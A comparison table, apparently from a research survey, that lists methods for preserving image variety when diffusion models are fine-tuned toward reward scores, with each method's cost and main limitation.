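| Early stopping | Saving and testing checkpoints | No | Among saved checkpoints | Variety may vanish before reward rises |
| TDPO-R | Critic, many more updates | No | No | Optimum is still collapsed |
| LoRA scaling | None | No | Yes | Weakens wanted changes; low recall |
| Low LoRA rank | None | No | No | Severe collapse still occurs at rank 8 |
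| ReFL, DRaFT-K | Less than full backpropagation | Yes | No | Shared weights also change the early steps |
| HRF | Repeated partial sampling | No | No | Small reward gain on the aesthetic score |
| AIG | None, but double the computation per image | No | Yes | Can't easily correct layout or counts |
| Combined generation | None, but two sets of weights | No | Yes | Can't easily correct layout or counts |
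| ImageReFL | Extra training on half-noised photographs | Yes | Yes | Adds quality, not variety, to combined generation |
| Reward ensembles and sums | Extra reward models | No | No | One image can still be best |
| Parrot | Extra reward models, prompt expander | No | Balance between rewards | Selection doesn't discourage copies |
| Mixed LoRAs | One run per reward | No | Yes | Keeps any loss the LoRAs share |
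| D2-Align | 3,000 steps to learn the correction | Yes | No | One image can still be best |
| MMD reward | Reference images | No | No | Untested alongside a quality reward |
| DiverseGRPO | Image distances, clustering | No | No | Broken images can earn the bonus |
| MultiMaxPO | Scorer for each attribute | No | No | Can't reinforce attributes that never appear |
| DRIFT | About 28% more time for its subset selection | No | No | Broken images can earn the bonus |
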